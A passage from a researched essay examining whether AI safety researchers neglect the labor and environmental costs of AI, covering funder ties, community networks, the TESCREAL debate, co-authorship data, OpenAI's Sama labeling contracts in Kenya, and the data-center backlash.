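Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization in order to serve Anthropic's interests. As a rejected applicant, she is not neutral, and Coefficient could have had other reasons. But her group demands a halt to AI development, so if she is right, Coefficient's ties to Anthropic limit safety work as well as criticism of data work.

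### Company money in AI ethics

Safety researchers can reply that AI ethics took company money too. Technology companies have sponsored FAccT, the ethics field's main conference. In March 2021, FAccT suspended its sponsorship arrangement with Google after the company had parted with Gebru and Mitchell. That same month, the conference hosted the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which has a section on energy.

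The reply shows that company money doesn't always produce silence, but not that the money has no effect, since Google did try to keep its employees' names off that paper. Company money may also help explain why Silva counted so few ethics papers on labor and the environment.

Losing a funder is also riskier in AI safety. FAccT could suspend Google's sponsorship and still hold its conference that month. A safety organization that fell out with Coefficient would have trouble replacing grants worth tens of millions of dollars, because so much of the field's money comes from that one foundation. Such a group has reason to be careful even if its funder has never objected to anything.

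### From a grant to a silence

None of the studies described here connects a safety grant to silence about AI's labor or environmental costs. The Abdallas counted ties, and so did Bosten and Kleinberg, but neither pair checked whether those ties changed what people studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw most of their examples from social media and older industries. Casper and colleagues argue that industry influences the evidence, but they don't test whether a particular grant changed a researcher's topics.

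A useful study could start with the applications that funders rejected. If Coefficient has received hardly any proposals to study data workers, the main explanation is probably who applies, which depends partly on the movement that supplies many of the field's recruits. Its priorities would be a better explanation if it rejected good proposals. The study could then compare how often applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one later wrote about labor or the environment. Because so few papers deal with either subject, this comparison would need many applicants or a more sensitive measure, such as interviews about projects the applicants had dropped.

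Coefficient has supported the MIT AI Risk Repository, which covers AI's labor and environmental costs, so taking its money doesn't rule out studying them. Moskovitz and Tuna have also given more to global health than to any other cause, so their foundation has long funded work that helps poor people now.

In 2026 Coefficient invited proposals on how advances in AI affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It expected to spend $10 million to $30 million, while it planned to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. A study of trauma among Kenyan content moderators might have qualified. Applications closed on August 21, and the resulting grants will show whether Coefficient funded any such research.

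## Shared beliefs, closed networks and the defense from priorities

A safety researcher who takes no money from a lab or its investors may still see AI much as the labs' leaders do. Some critics think this shared outlook is the most important tie, because nobody has to pay or pressure people who already agree. Safety researchers tend to reply that the beliefs are sound, and that anyone who held them would work on preventing extinction before protecting wages.

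### How the community passes on its ideas

The main study of these beliefs is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. According to Princeton CITP, a university center that hosted a talk about the research, they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community," a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

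Ahmed and her colleagues did an ethnographic study of four parts of the community's life. Newcomers learn from web forums and career advice which problems matter and which jobs address them. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI. The community's research papers turn its fears into technical problems, and its prize competitions draw more people to work on them.

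They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and, through this community, takes a job building language models at a technology company. If such careers are common, many lab employees settled on their priorities before they had an employer to please.

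*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research standards, draws on the study's less flattering findings. Ahmed and her colleagues thought the community's influence came partly from close-knit networks and shared jargon. They noted that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would end up thinking alike.

The study is good evidence that the community teaches its beliefs to newcomers. It can't show whether safety researchers are more closed than other academics, who also have mentors, forums and prizes, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics or other fields in depth. The study is also somewhat circular. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote its description of safety practitioners as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events," and the members of a group defined by that interest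 will necessarily share it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* illustrates how small the field's social world is. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (where METR began), and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at a frontier lab.

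Networks like this can spread a lab's research preferences to people it doesn't employ. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided." Researchers in this field try to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal parts. Hendrycks attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. That is his opinion, but Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, described similar incentives in a 2024 paper: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

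Safety researchers were isolated partly because, until recently, most academics dismissed concern about AI and extinction as fringe. Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Safety researchers then built their own places to publish. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that a common reason non-academic safety researchers gave him for avoiding the usual conferences was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

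That habit could lead papers to overlook production harms. A conference reviewer from another field might ask what the people who rated a model's answers earned, but a reader who shares the author's worries about deceptive models probably wouldn't think to ask.

### The TESCREAL argument

Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that Hendrix discussed with some of its contributors. The issue also included a more sweeping paper by Gebru and Torres.

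Gebru and Torres ask how building artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in the field. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their answer, which is that the values behind the goal descend from eugenics, the movement that sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They see the same ambition in seven modern schools of thought, whose initials make up the name TESCREAL:

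- transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism and cosmism, two closely related hopes of settling space and creating minds very different from ours;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence;
- rationalism, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism;
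- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres group people who want to build advanced AI quickly with people who want to stop it. If that grouping is right, lab leaders and safety researchers hope for the same technological future and disagree about how to reach it safely, so both would regard harm to today's data labelers as minor.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label “TESCREAL” is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

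Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Large funders in the movement also divide their money between people alive now and future generations. Brennan adds that hardly anyone works on AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance of helping vast numbers of future people. Most of those who worry about advanced AI expect it well before 2100.

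Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think of future generations. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that a risk that size would lead longtermists to favor drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on airplanes, if they had no bigger risk to worry about.

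This is a good reply to the claim that a strange philosophy explains the silence, but a weaker one to the broader claim that safety researchers and lab leaders think alike, because factual beliefs can spread through a closed network as easily as moral ones. Gebru and Torres argue mainly from the history of ideas and Brennan from counterexamples, so neither side has established how many safety researchers hold each of the seven views.

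### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety and papers with only ethics keywords as pure ethics. These two groups were almost equal in size, and 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed.

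The study linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The share of same-side links was 73.5 percent among links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent among links involving an ethics researcher.

Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1 percent as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one subject, but their own numbers make that doubtful. Suppose there are *a* links within safety, *b* within ethics and *c* between them. Then *a*/(*a* + *c*) is 0.735 and *b*/(*b* + *c*) is 0.682, which makes *a* about 2.77*c* and *b* about 2.14*c*. The share of links that stay on one side is

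(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*) = 4.92 / 5.92 = 0.831

This matches Roytburg and Miller's overall figure, so they apparently counted only two groups. But 51 percent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped those people or assigned each of them to a side, and either way the 83.1 percent makes the fields look more separate than their members are. The separation is still real, because only about 51 percent of the links would stay on one side if people chose co-authors without regard to subject.

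Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is weaker. They write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of this concentration exists because a few people write with many others, as in most sciences.

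The share of researchers who can reach each other through a short chain of co-authors is a better sign of distance. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled network. The gap is noticeable, but the two groups are far from completely separated.

None of this can show why researchers keep to their own field. Co-authors usually share a department, an employer, a supervisor or a method, so they would cluster even if they had no opinion of the other field. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields' themes overlap. But a co-authorship map looks the same whether researchers dislike each other, disagree about extinction or never meet. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that researchers can read and respect work by people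 they never write with.

Their analysis also doesn't include employers or funders. They left out preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears, and they relied on keyword searches, which reveal little about what an author thinks of data workers. Someone could use their public dataset to check whether safety researchers at labs are more cut off from ethics than those at universities. If the two groups were equally cut off, lab employment would be a poor explanation of the divide.

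### What the pause letter's signers believed

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training offers a small check on whether people who warn about AI share one outlook. DAIR blamed the letter's omissions on longtermism. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some early signatories for their views. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, it was not peer reviewed, and they let the interviewees approve how it represented them.

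Almost none of the interviewees expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but wanted technology leaders to say publicly that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Others were most worried about misinformation, unemployment or fraud. James Koppel, a programmer, feared extinction and argued that even a 1 percent chance of it should be enough to stop development.

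Some interviewees raised harms from producing AI that the letter does not mention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that Kenyan content moderators earned a tiny fraction of an ordinary Meta salary and got no psychological support. Others were concerned about the people who label training data. Very few mentioned the environment. Winfield thought it absurd to pursue ever more complex AI during a climate emergency, and another signer, Arvind Tiwary, sent the students a paper on ChatGPT's water use.

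So a person can be angry about data work and still sign a letter that doesn't mention it. The letter's omissions were already weak evidence about its signers because it was so short, and this makes them weaker. Longtermism may explain what the Future of Life Institute wrote, but not why most of these signers added their names.

The interviews are less useful for judging safety researchers, because the signers included law professors, retired academics and company executives, and only about a quarter of those approached replied. Still, many of the people interviewed worked at universities and criticized the companies freely, and most of them said nothing about energy or water. Pressure from a lab is unlikely to explain their silence. A conversation about why a technology is dangerous probably leads people to talk about its uses instead.

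### The defense from priorities

The main reply to the critics is that safety researchers chose their subject because human extinction would be worse than anything else AI could do. The reply doesn't depend on longtermism. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The case depends on counting them only at far smaller probabilities, such as one in a billion, where the average falls to eight lives.

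The difficult part of this calculation is estimating the probability that a project makes a difference. Even if the danger is large, one more paper on deceptive models might do nothing to reduce it, while a campaign for better contracts could help several hundred data workers with near certainty. People who use the defense need to show that their own work reduces the risk, which is harder than showing that extinction is bad.

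A second defense, which doesn't depend on any view about extinction, is that researchers specialize and have no duty to write about every harm related to their subject. The policy writer Séb Krier has compared the quarrel between safety and ethics to geothermal engineers being angry at scientists who work on carbon capture. Critics sometimes ask for a narrower discussion themselves. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Safety researchers can reasonably ask to leave data centers to others if ethics researchers may do the same with extinction.

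Neither defense covers how a team treats its own data workers. Reporting what people earned for writing abusive prompts takes a few sentences, and protecting their health costs a modest sum, so prioritizing extinction risk doesn't excuse failing to do either.

Safety researchers also point out that their worry is older than any frontier lab. Wang notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machines dominating us would come "nearer and nearer" as they became more capable. Yudkowsky founded what became MIRI around 2000, and Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips in 2003, 12 years before OpenAI was founded.

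This history explains how the field began better than it explains the silence now. In 2003, no large workforce labeled data for chatbots and no training run used gigawatt-hours of electricity, so nobody was neglecting these harms. The question is why the field didn't take them up once they existed. Most of its growth is recent, so the typical author joined when the labs were already rich and famous, and may have had different reasons from Yudkowsky's.

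### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often add that even sincere concern about extinction does damage, because it draws attention and money away from harms that are already happening. If that were true, a safety researcher's choice of subject would hurt data workers whatever her motives.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks this argument into steps and questions the causal ones. Investment in AI did rise with talk of extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both. Companies also worry about present harms that could hurt their brands, and OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of all kinds of harm. The paper accepts that talk of extinction can distract when it concerns only systems that don't exist and plays down current problems.

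The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Its three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, tested news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate social harm or a benefit. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

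The result is persuasive about ordinary readers, who can worry about two things at once. Research budgets and parliamentary time, however, are fixed, so giving more to one issue leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

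One analysis from late 2023 did look at institutions. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, checked whether attention to other harms fell after public interest in extinction surged that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge. In a statistical model of Google searches, interest in extinction had mostly negligible effects, apart from a moderate fall in searches for copyright and a moderate rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics organization. The author admitted that the model left out other likely influences.

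Some evidence supports the other side. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organizers said they wanted an international meeting to deal with dangers that were global by nature, and that existing bodies were better placed to handle the rest.

Hardly any of this is about production harms. The analysis covered searches for algorithmic bias, copyright and autonomous weapons but not for data workers or water. Some critics of the executive order complained that it focused on the uses of AI and included too little about data and development, where production harms occur.

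The funding figures come closer, because they include DAIR, which studies data workers. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its yearly support from about $330,000 to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation also gave DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, but the analysis lists no renewal. If there wasn't one, DAIR's yearly income from the two foundations fell by about a third. Foundations make and end grants for many reasons, and these figures can't show that talk of extinction played any part.

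Environmental campaigning offers a parallel. Burning fossil fuels causes both climate change and air pollution, and air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Rich countries have cut their air pollution over the same decades in which they came to care about the climate, though a few people who work on pollution complain that the climate takes all the attention. Perhaps these countries would have cut pollution faster if they had not also been concerned with the climate, but it is at least possible to work on a long-term danger without abandoning a present one from the same source.

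### Causes and reasons

The critics describe where safety researchers' beliefs come from, and the researchers defend those beliefs as true. Both can be right. Someone may fear extinction because her friends do, or because she read *Superintelligence* at 19, and the fear may still be well founded.

The origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it when people would probably have come to hold it whether or not it was true. Origin also matters when we treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a careful person is twice as likely to conclude that AI threatens humanity if it does than if it doesn't. If ten people reach that conclusion independently, we should multiply our odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten took it from the same book and never checked it, we should only double our odds. When a field recruits people who already share its central belief, their consensus is only weak evidence for that belief.

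Some safety research is open to this doubt. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI with research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The paper notes that most work on scheming is written by a small, overlapping group who already expected superhuman AI soon. It treats the risk as serious and calls for more rigorous experiments.

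The same test applies to the critics, since ethics researchers also write mostly with one another. It is also unfair to attribute all belief in the danger to the influence of a closed network, since Wiener feared it long before there was a community to learn it from.

Putting extinction first requires judging how serious other harms are, and that judgment gets less scrutiny than the one about extinction. The late-2023 analysis, written by someone who knows the community well, describes people worried about extinction as constantly agonizing over its probability while engaging little with the scale of other risks. This is only an impression, and in the writer's view most ethics researchers did little of either. If it is accurate, though, many safety researchers have never compared the harms they study with the harms of producing AI. They may have ranked them correctly, but they would be relying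 on the people around them for half of the comparison.

Critics say that safety researchers ignore data workers because they believe extinction matters more, and defenders of those priorities give the same explanation more approvingly. Whether the belief is true matters less for explaining the silence. The two sides disagree about the cause only when critics add that the labs are responsible for the belief.

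### Influence in the other direction

The history suggests that the safety community influenced the labs before the labs influenced it. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, writings on AI doom inspired Altman to found OpenAI. In the early 2010s, people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit went to DeepMind because it gave them more resources and freedom to work on safety than universities did. Anthropic's founders included people worried about large-scale risks.

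If so, lab leaders and safety researchers think alike because they got their ideas from the same source, and their similar outlook is poor evidence that one side captured the other. Gebru's own account of how the race to build advanced AI began is compatible with this, since she faults the shared ideas and treats the labs as one of their consequences.

The labs can now influence which of the old ideas prosper, because they pay the highest salaries in the field and control the most capable models. The belief that safety researchers should work with the companies building advanced AI is much more useful to a lab than Yudkowsky's belief that everyone should stop building it. But neither belief leads people to write about data workers, as Rogero's case against working at the labs showed.

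Critics can still use this history against the defense from priorities. A specialist in car crashes can say with a clear conscience that the workers who mine the car industry's materials are someone else's subject, because the specialist didn't help to found the mining companies. If the safety community's ideas, money and recruits helped to create the frontier labs, its members have a harder time saying that about the people who label the labs' data.

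## How the safety community responded to reports on data workers and data centers

Some data labeling is done only to make AI systems safer. The best-known example is the labeling for the filter that OpenAI built to keep ChatGPT from writing abusive text. When journalists reported on the Kenyans who had done this work, people in the safety community had to decide what to say about harm that a lab's contractor had caused while doing safety work. Opposition to data centers later raised a similar question about environmental harm.

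### How people train a toxicity filter

GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much text by hand, according to the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023).

OpenAI instead trained a second AI system to recognize abuse, as social media companies had done. People read passages and label them with terms such as "hate speech" or "sexual abuse." From enough labeled examples, the system learns which wording tends to go with each label, and it can rate text that nobody has read. OpenAI built this detector into ChatGPT to catch abusive answers before users saw them. The detector could also help remove similar text from later models' training data.

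The labelers have to read the worst passages and judge the unclear ones. In March 2022 one of them asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a rape story in which the victim's consent later became ambiguous. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply. Questions like this help determine what a filter will count as violence, so raising them is close to what researchers do when they define a category. The question is also evidence that using a contractor did not cut off all contact between the workers and OpenAI's researchers.

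### The Sama contracts

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya and Uganda that markets itself as an "ethical AI" business. Three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, covered descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers did the job, split into one team per subject.

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. All four said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama disputed several of their claims.

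| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | Rare; managers repeatedly refused one worker's requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker who labeled 250 in a shift would have had about two minutes for each, so 250 is plausible only if most passages were short. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 at the time, slightly more than the most junior labelers took home.

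OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. The company defended the labeling as "a necessary step" in reducing violent and sexual content in training data. So OpenAI treated the labeling as part of its safety work and the labelers' conditions as Sama's responsibility.

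OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. If the whole $200,000 had bought labor at that rate, it would have paid for 16,000 hours, and the workers would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000. Doubling their take-home pay would have cost the same amount again, a small sum for a company reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation about a year later. If OpenAI had a reason to keep its researchers quiet about these wages, it was to avoid embarrassment rather than to save money.

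In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. Within weeks Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories of images after the pilot began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four workers told Perrigo that managers had given them a different reason, bad publicity from a TIME story about Sama's Facebook moderators.

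Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects and no longer received their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One labeler recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families."

That reaction complicates one possible solution, having AI systems do the rating. Delaney and colleagues mentioned that human feedback is slow and expensive, which is a reason to automate it whatever happens to the raters. Automation would also spare people from reading such material, and a safety researcher could fairly defend it on those grounds. But the Sama workers would have lost income along with the distressing work, unless someone had found them other jobs at the same pay.

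### What outside researchers changed at Sama

*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) describes visits by researchers from the universities of Essex and Oxford to three of Sama's centers in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. By then the OpenAI project had been over for a year and Sama had given up content moderation to concentrate on labeling images, so the findings are about the company rather than the toxicity filter.

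Sama had invited the researchers and arranged most of the 46 interviews with workers and managers. This could have made the company look better than it was, but the researchers also found current and former employees on their own. Most workers reported contracts of one to three months, although senior managers had described yearly ones. Between projects, people waited "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. Some worked unpaid hours to meet their targets, and women described managers who offered jobs in return for sex. Sama's own impact team had calculated a living wage of about $201 a month for Kenya, and some employees earned less.

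Muldoon and colleagues also report evidence in Sama's favor. In a three-year randomized trial, people who received training and a job there earned 40 percent more on average than those who did not. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms thought Sama was one of the better employers.

The visits were part of Fairwork, a project that scores companies on how they treat workers. Sama scored 0 out of 10 in August 2023. By December its score had risen to 5, after it raised basic pay to its own living wage, extended the standard contract to 12 months and ended its use of software that monitored workers' screens. The researchers confirmed the changes with some of the people they had interviewed.

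They also found that some of the better conditions at Sama came about because clients asked for them. A lab's safety team is often such a client. It could ask a contractor about wages and contract lengths before buying labels, without starting a research program or moving anyone off work on extinction risk.

In April 2026 Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a large contract (TechCabal, 2026, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a worker it calls Grace, who had been at Sama for more than a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax. She said Sama had blamed the layoffs on a Swedish newspaper's report about the intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses record. By November Sama was liquidating and had told its creditors that lawsuits were a cause (Perrigo,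 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

Outside attention from the Fairwork visits led to better pay and contracts for data workers within months. The Meta case could be used to defend silence, on the grounds that publicity makes data workers lose their jobs. But the workers' explanation in that case is secondhand, and neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's questions.

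Data workers have meanwhile begun to speak for themselves through the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organization that campaigns for higher pay, better benefits and mental health care, and an end to strict nondisclosure agreements. In 2026 it held one of its largest events so far, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* profiles its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to label pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job as the human typing messages for AI "sex bots." He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

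One speaker at the event told the data labelers that their fight for labor rights was also a fight for the environment. Safety researchers who have discussed production harms have usually treated labor and environmental harms separately.

### How outsourcing hides the work

A safety researcher can use labeled data without learning anything about the people who labeled it. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), a report by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, describes their work as essential but largely invisible. According to Arends, SOMO found almost 500 companies collecting or labeling data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Some contracts pass through further subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

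Some researchers never need to deal with a contractor, because Amazon's cloud customers can hire labelers through vendors that Amazon recommends, using the same service that rents them computers. SOMO found that such platforms don't appear to screen the vendors for working conditions or give customers information about them.

Suppose a university team buys 10,000 labels this way for a study of harmful answers. The team will know the price, the instructions it wrote and how often two labelers agreed, and it can report all of that in the paper. It won't know what the labelers earned, whether they had counseling or which country they live in unless it asks. The team could therefore describe its method accurately and in full detail without mentioning the workers' conditions.

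Contract prices can also mislead them. Someone at OpenAI who looked up the Sama contracts would have seen a rate of $12.50 an hour, more than eight times the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, and might have concluded that the labelers were well paid. OpenAI also does not name its outsourcing firms, and nondisclosure agreements discourage the workers from describing what they do.

All of this can happen without anyone protecting a lab, and it affects researchers with no lab ties too. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told Arends that she would have had good pay and protection if Meta had employed her directly. Lab employees can more easily see how their colleagues are treated than how a contractor treats someone in Nairobi.

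Outsourcing is a weaker excuse for the companies than for individual researchers. Sama's staff did their work for Meta in Meta's own software, which recorded their productivity and bathroom breaks, so Meta had detailed information about them. OpenAI signed its contracts with Sama in 2021, the same year that the Partnership on AI, a coalition it belonged to, published guidance on choosing labeling firms, setting pay and communicating directly with workers.

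Ignorance also became a less plausible explanation for the silence after TIME published its investigation in January 2023. A researcher who had read it could no longer assume that paying a contractor well meant paying its workers well. Later statements from people in the safety community are therefore better evidence of their priorities than omissions from their earlier papers.

### A thread about two dollars an hour

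A user on the Effective Altruism Forum called the news about OpenAI and Sama "sickening" and described it as exploitation by the rich. The user proposed that effective altruist organizations hire more people in developing countries and pay them well. Readers voted the post down to a score of −23, and after criticism the user decided to unpublish it because it lacked nuance.

The thread had six comments, and none of them defended OpenAI outright. One reader was glad to learn about the case, blamed the low score on the post's title, and suggested reposting it with a title that described what had happened. Another, writing from a "Uganda-centric perspective," said $2 an hour seemed a pretty good wage for this kind of work in Kenya. The same person considered the issue important, regretted that few people would see the discussion, and wondered whether a vague sympathy for capitalism had influenced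 the votes.

The author accepted that $2 was better than no pay, but objected that the work was creating mental health patients in a country where they couldn't get good support. The objection is the stronger argument, because a wage can be normal for a city and still be poor compensation for reading about child abuse all week. The pay also compared less well with local wages than the commenter supposed, since junior labelers earned closer to $1.32.

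The votes may have been a reaction to the post's accusatory title and brief argument, as one reader thought, though a critic could take the score as evidence that effective altruists did not want to hear about data workers. The author also drew a general moral about exploitation from two news stories, and forum users who value careful argument would probably have disliked a similar post on another subject. A detailed post about Sama with a neutral title would have been a fairer test of their interest in data workers.

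Threads like this are easy to miss when measuring the field's silence. A count of published posts about data work could omit this one because its author meant to withdraw it. It would appear in a count of every mention, although its proposal was about hiring by effective altruist organizations and would not have changed how labs treat their contractors' staff.

### Masley on the data-center backlash

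Data centers have led to longer arguments. In 2026 Andy Masley, the effective altruist who had challenged Karen Hao's water figures, published an essay on how opposition to data centers relates to his fear of advanced AI. Readers had asked why he didn't go along with claims he considered false, since public anger might slow AI down. Masley called his opinions speculative. He had once decided to pause his writing about data centers because he wasn't sure it was good for the world.

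Masley concluded that the backlash is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, partly because of its practical effects. Companies that meet local opposition usually build somewhere else. He cited an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if no blocked data center moved elsewhere. The most capable models are trained at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as he knew, no local campaign had blocked one of them. He expected restrictions to make chatbots slower and more expensive for the public while the training that worried him continued.

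Other reasons concern politics and public opinion. In a poll Masley discusses, very few opponents of data centers gave reasons resembling AI safety concerns. He worries that voters will see a ban on data centers as the toughest position on AI, so politicians could get credit for a ban without regulating the models, though he admits he doesn't know whether this will happen. He also thinks that people who consider each prompt a terrible waste find it hard to believe it is doing something powerful, and so stop paying attention to what AI can do.

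Masley's last reason is honesty. Safety advocates make claims that sound extreme, so he thinks they should be especially careful about simple facts if they want people to listen. He says nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has ever asked him to keep quiet about the statistics in order to slow AI down.

Most of these arguments would hold even if the environmental harm were as large as the critics believe. A ban that delays AI by a few hours would do little for safety, but it could spare a town noise or a polluting power plant. People who oppose a data center for those reasons are not trying to slow AI progress, so telling them that a ban won't slow it does not address their concerns. Masley's separate claim that they are mistaken about the effects on their communities does. He believes that most would allow the buildings if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits.

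The essay does not fit the critics' explanation well. Masley's conclusions about data centers are convenient for the labs, but he also wants governments to regulate the models, which is inconvenient for them. He writes that people who want AI to slow down have a reason to exaggerate the harm of data centers, or at least to let others do so, and that safety advocates should resist the temptation. If he is right about the temptation, advocates who stay out of the campaign against data centers are turning down a possible ally against the labs, which is hard to attribute to the labs' influence.

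Masley names one outcome that would prove him wrong: a national moratorium on data centers combined with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks this combination might be good policy. He also concedes that he may have reached his views because they fit conveniently with his beliefs about AI safety.

### Complaints from inside the community

Other members of the community think safety advocates have paid too little attention to AI's physical impact. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer accused the field of never asking whether the planet's physical systems can support the AI that companies plan to build. The writer pointed to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, which covers the trustworthiness of general-purpose systems but not energy, minerals or other physical limits.

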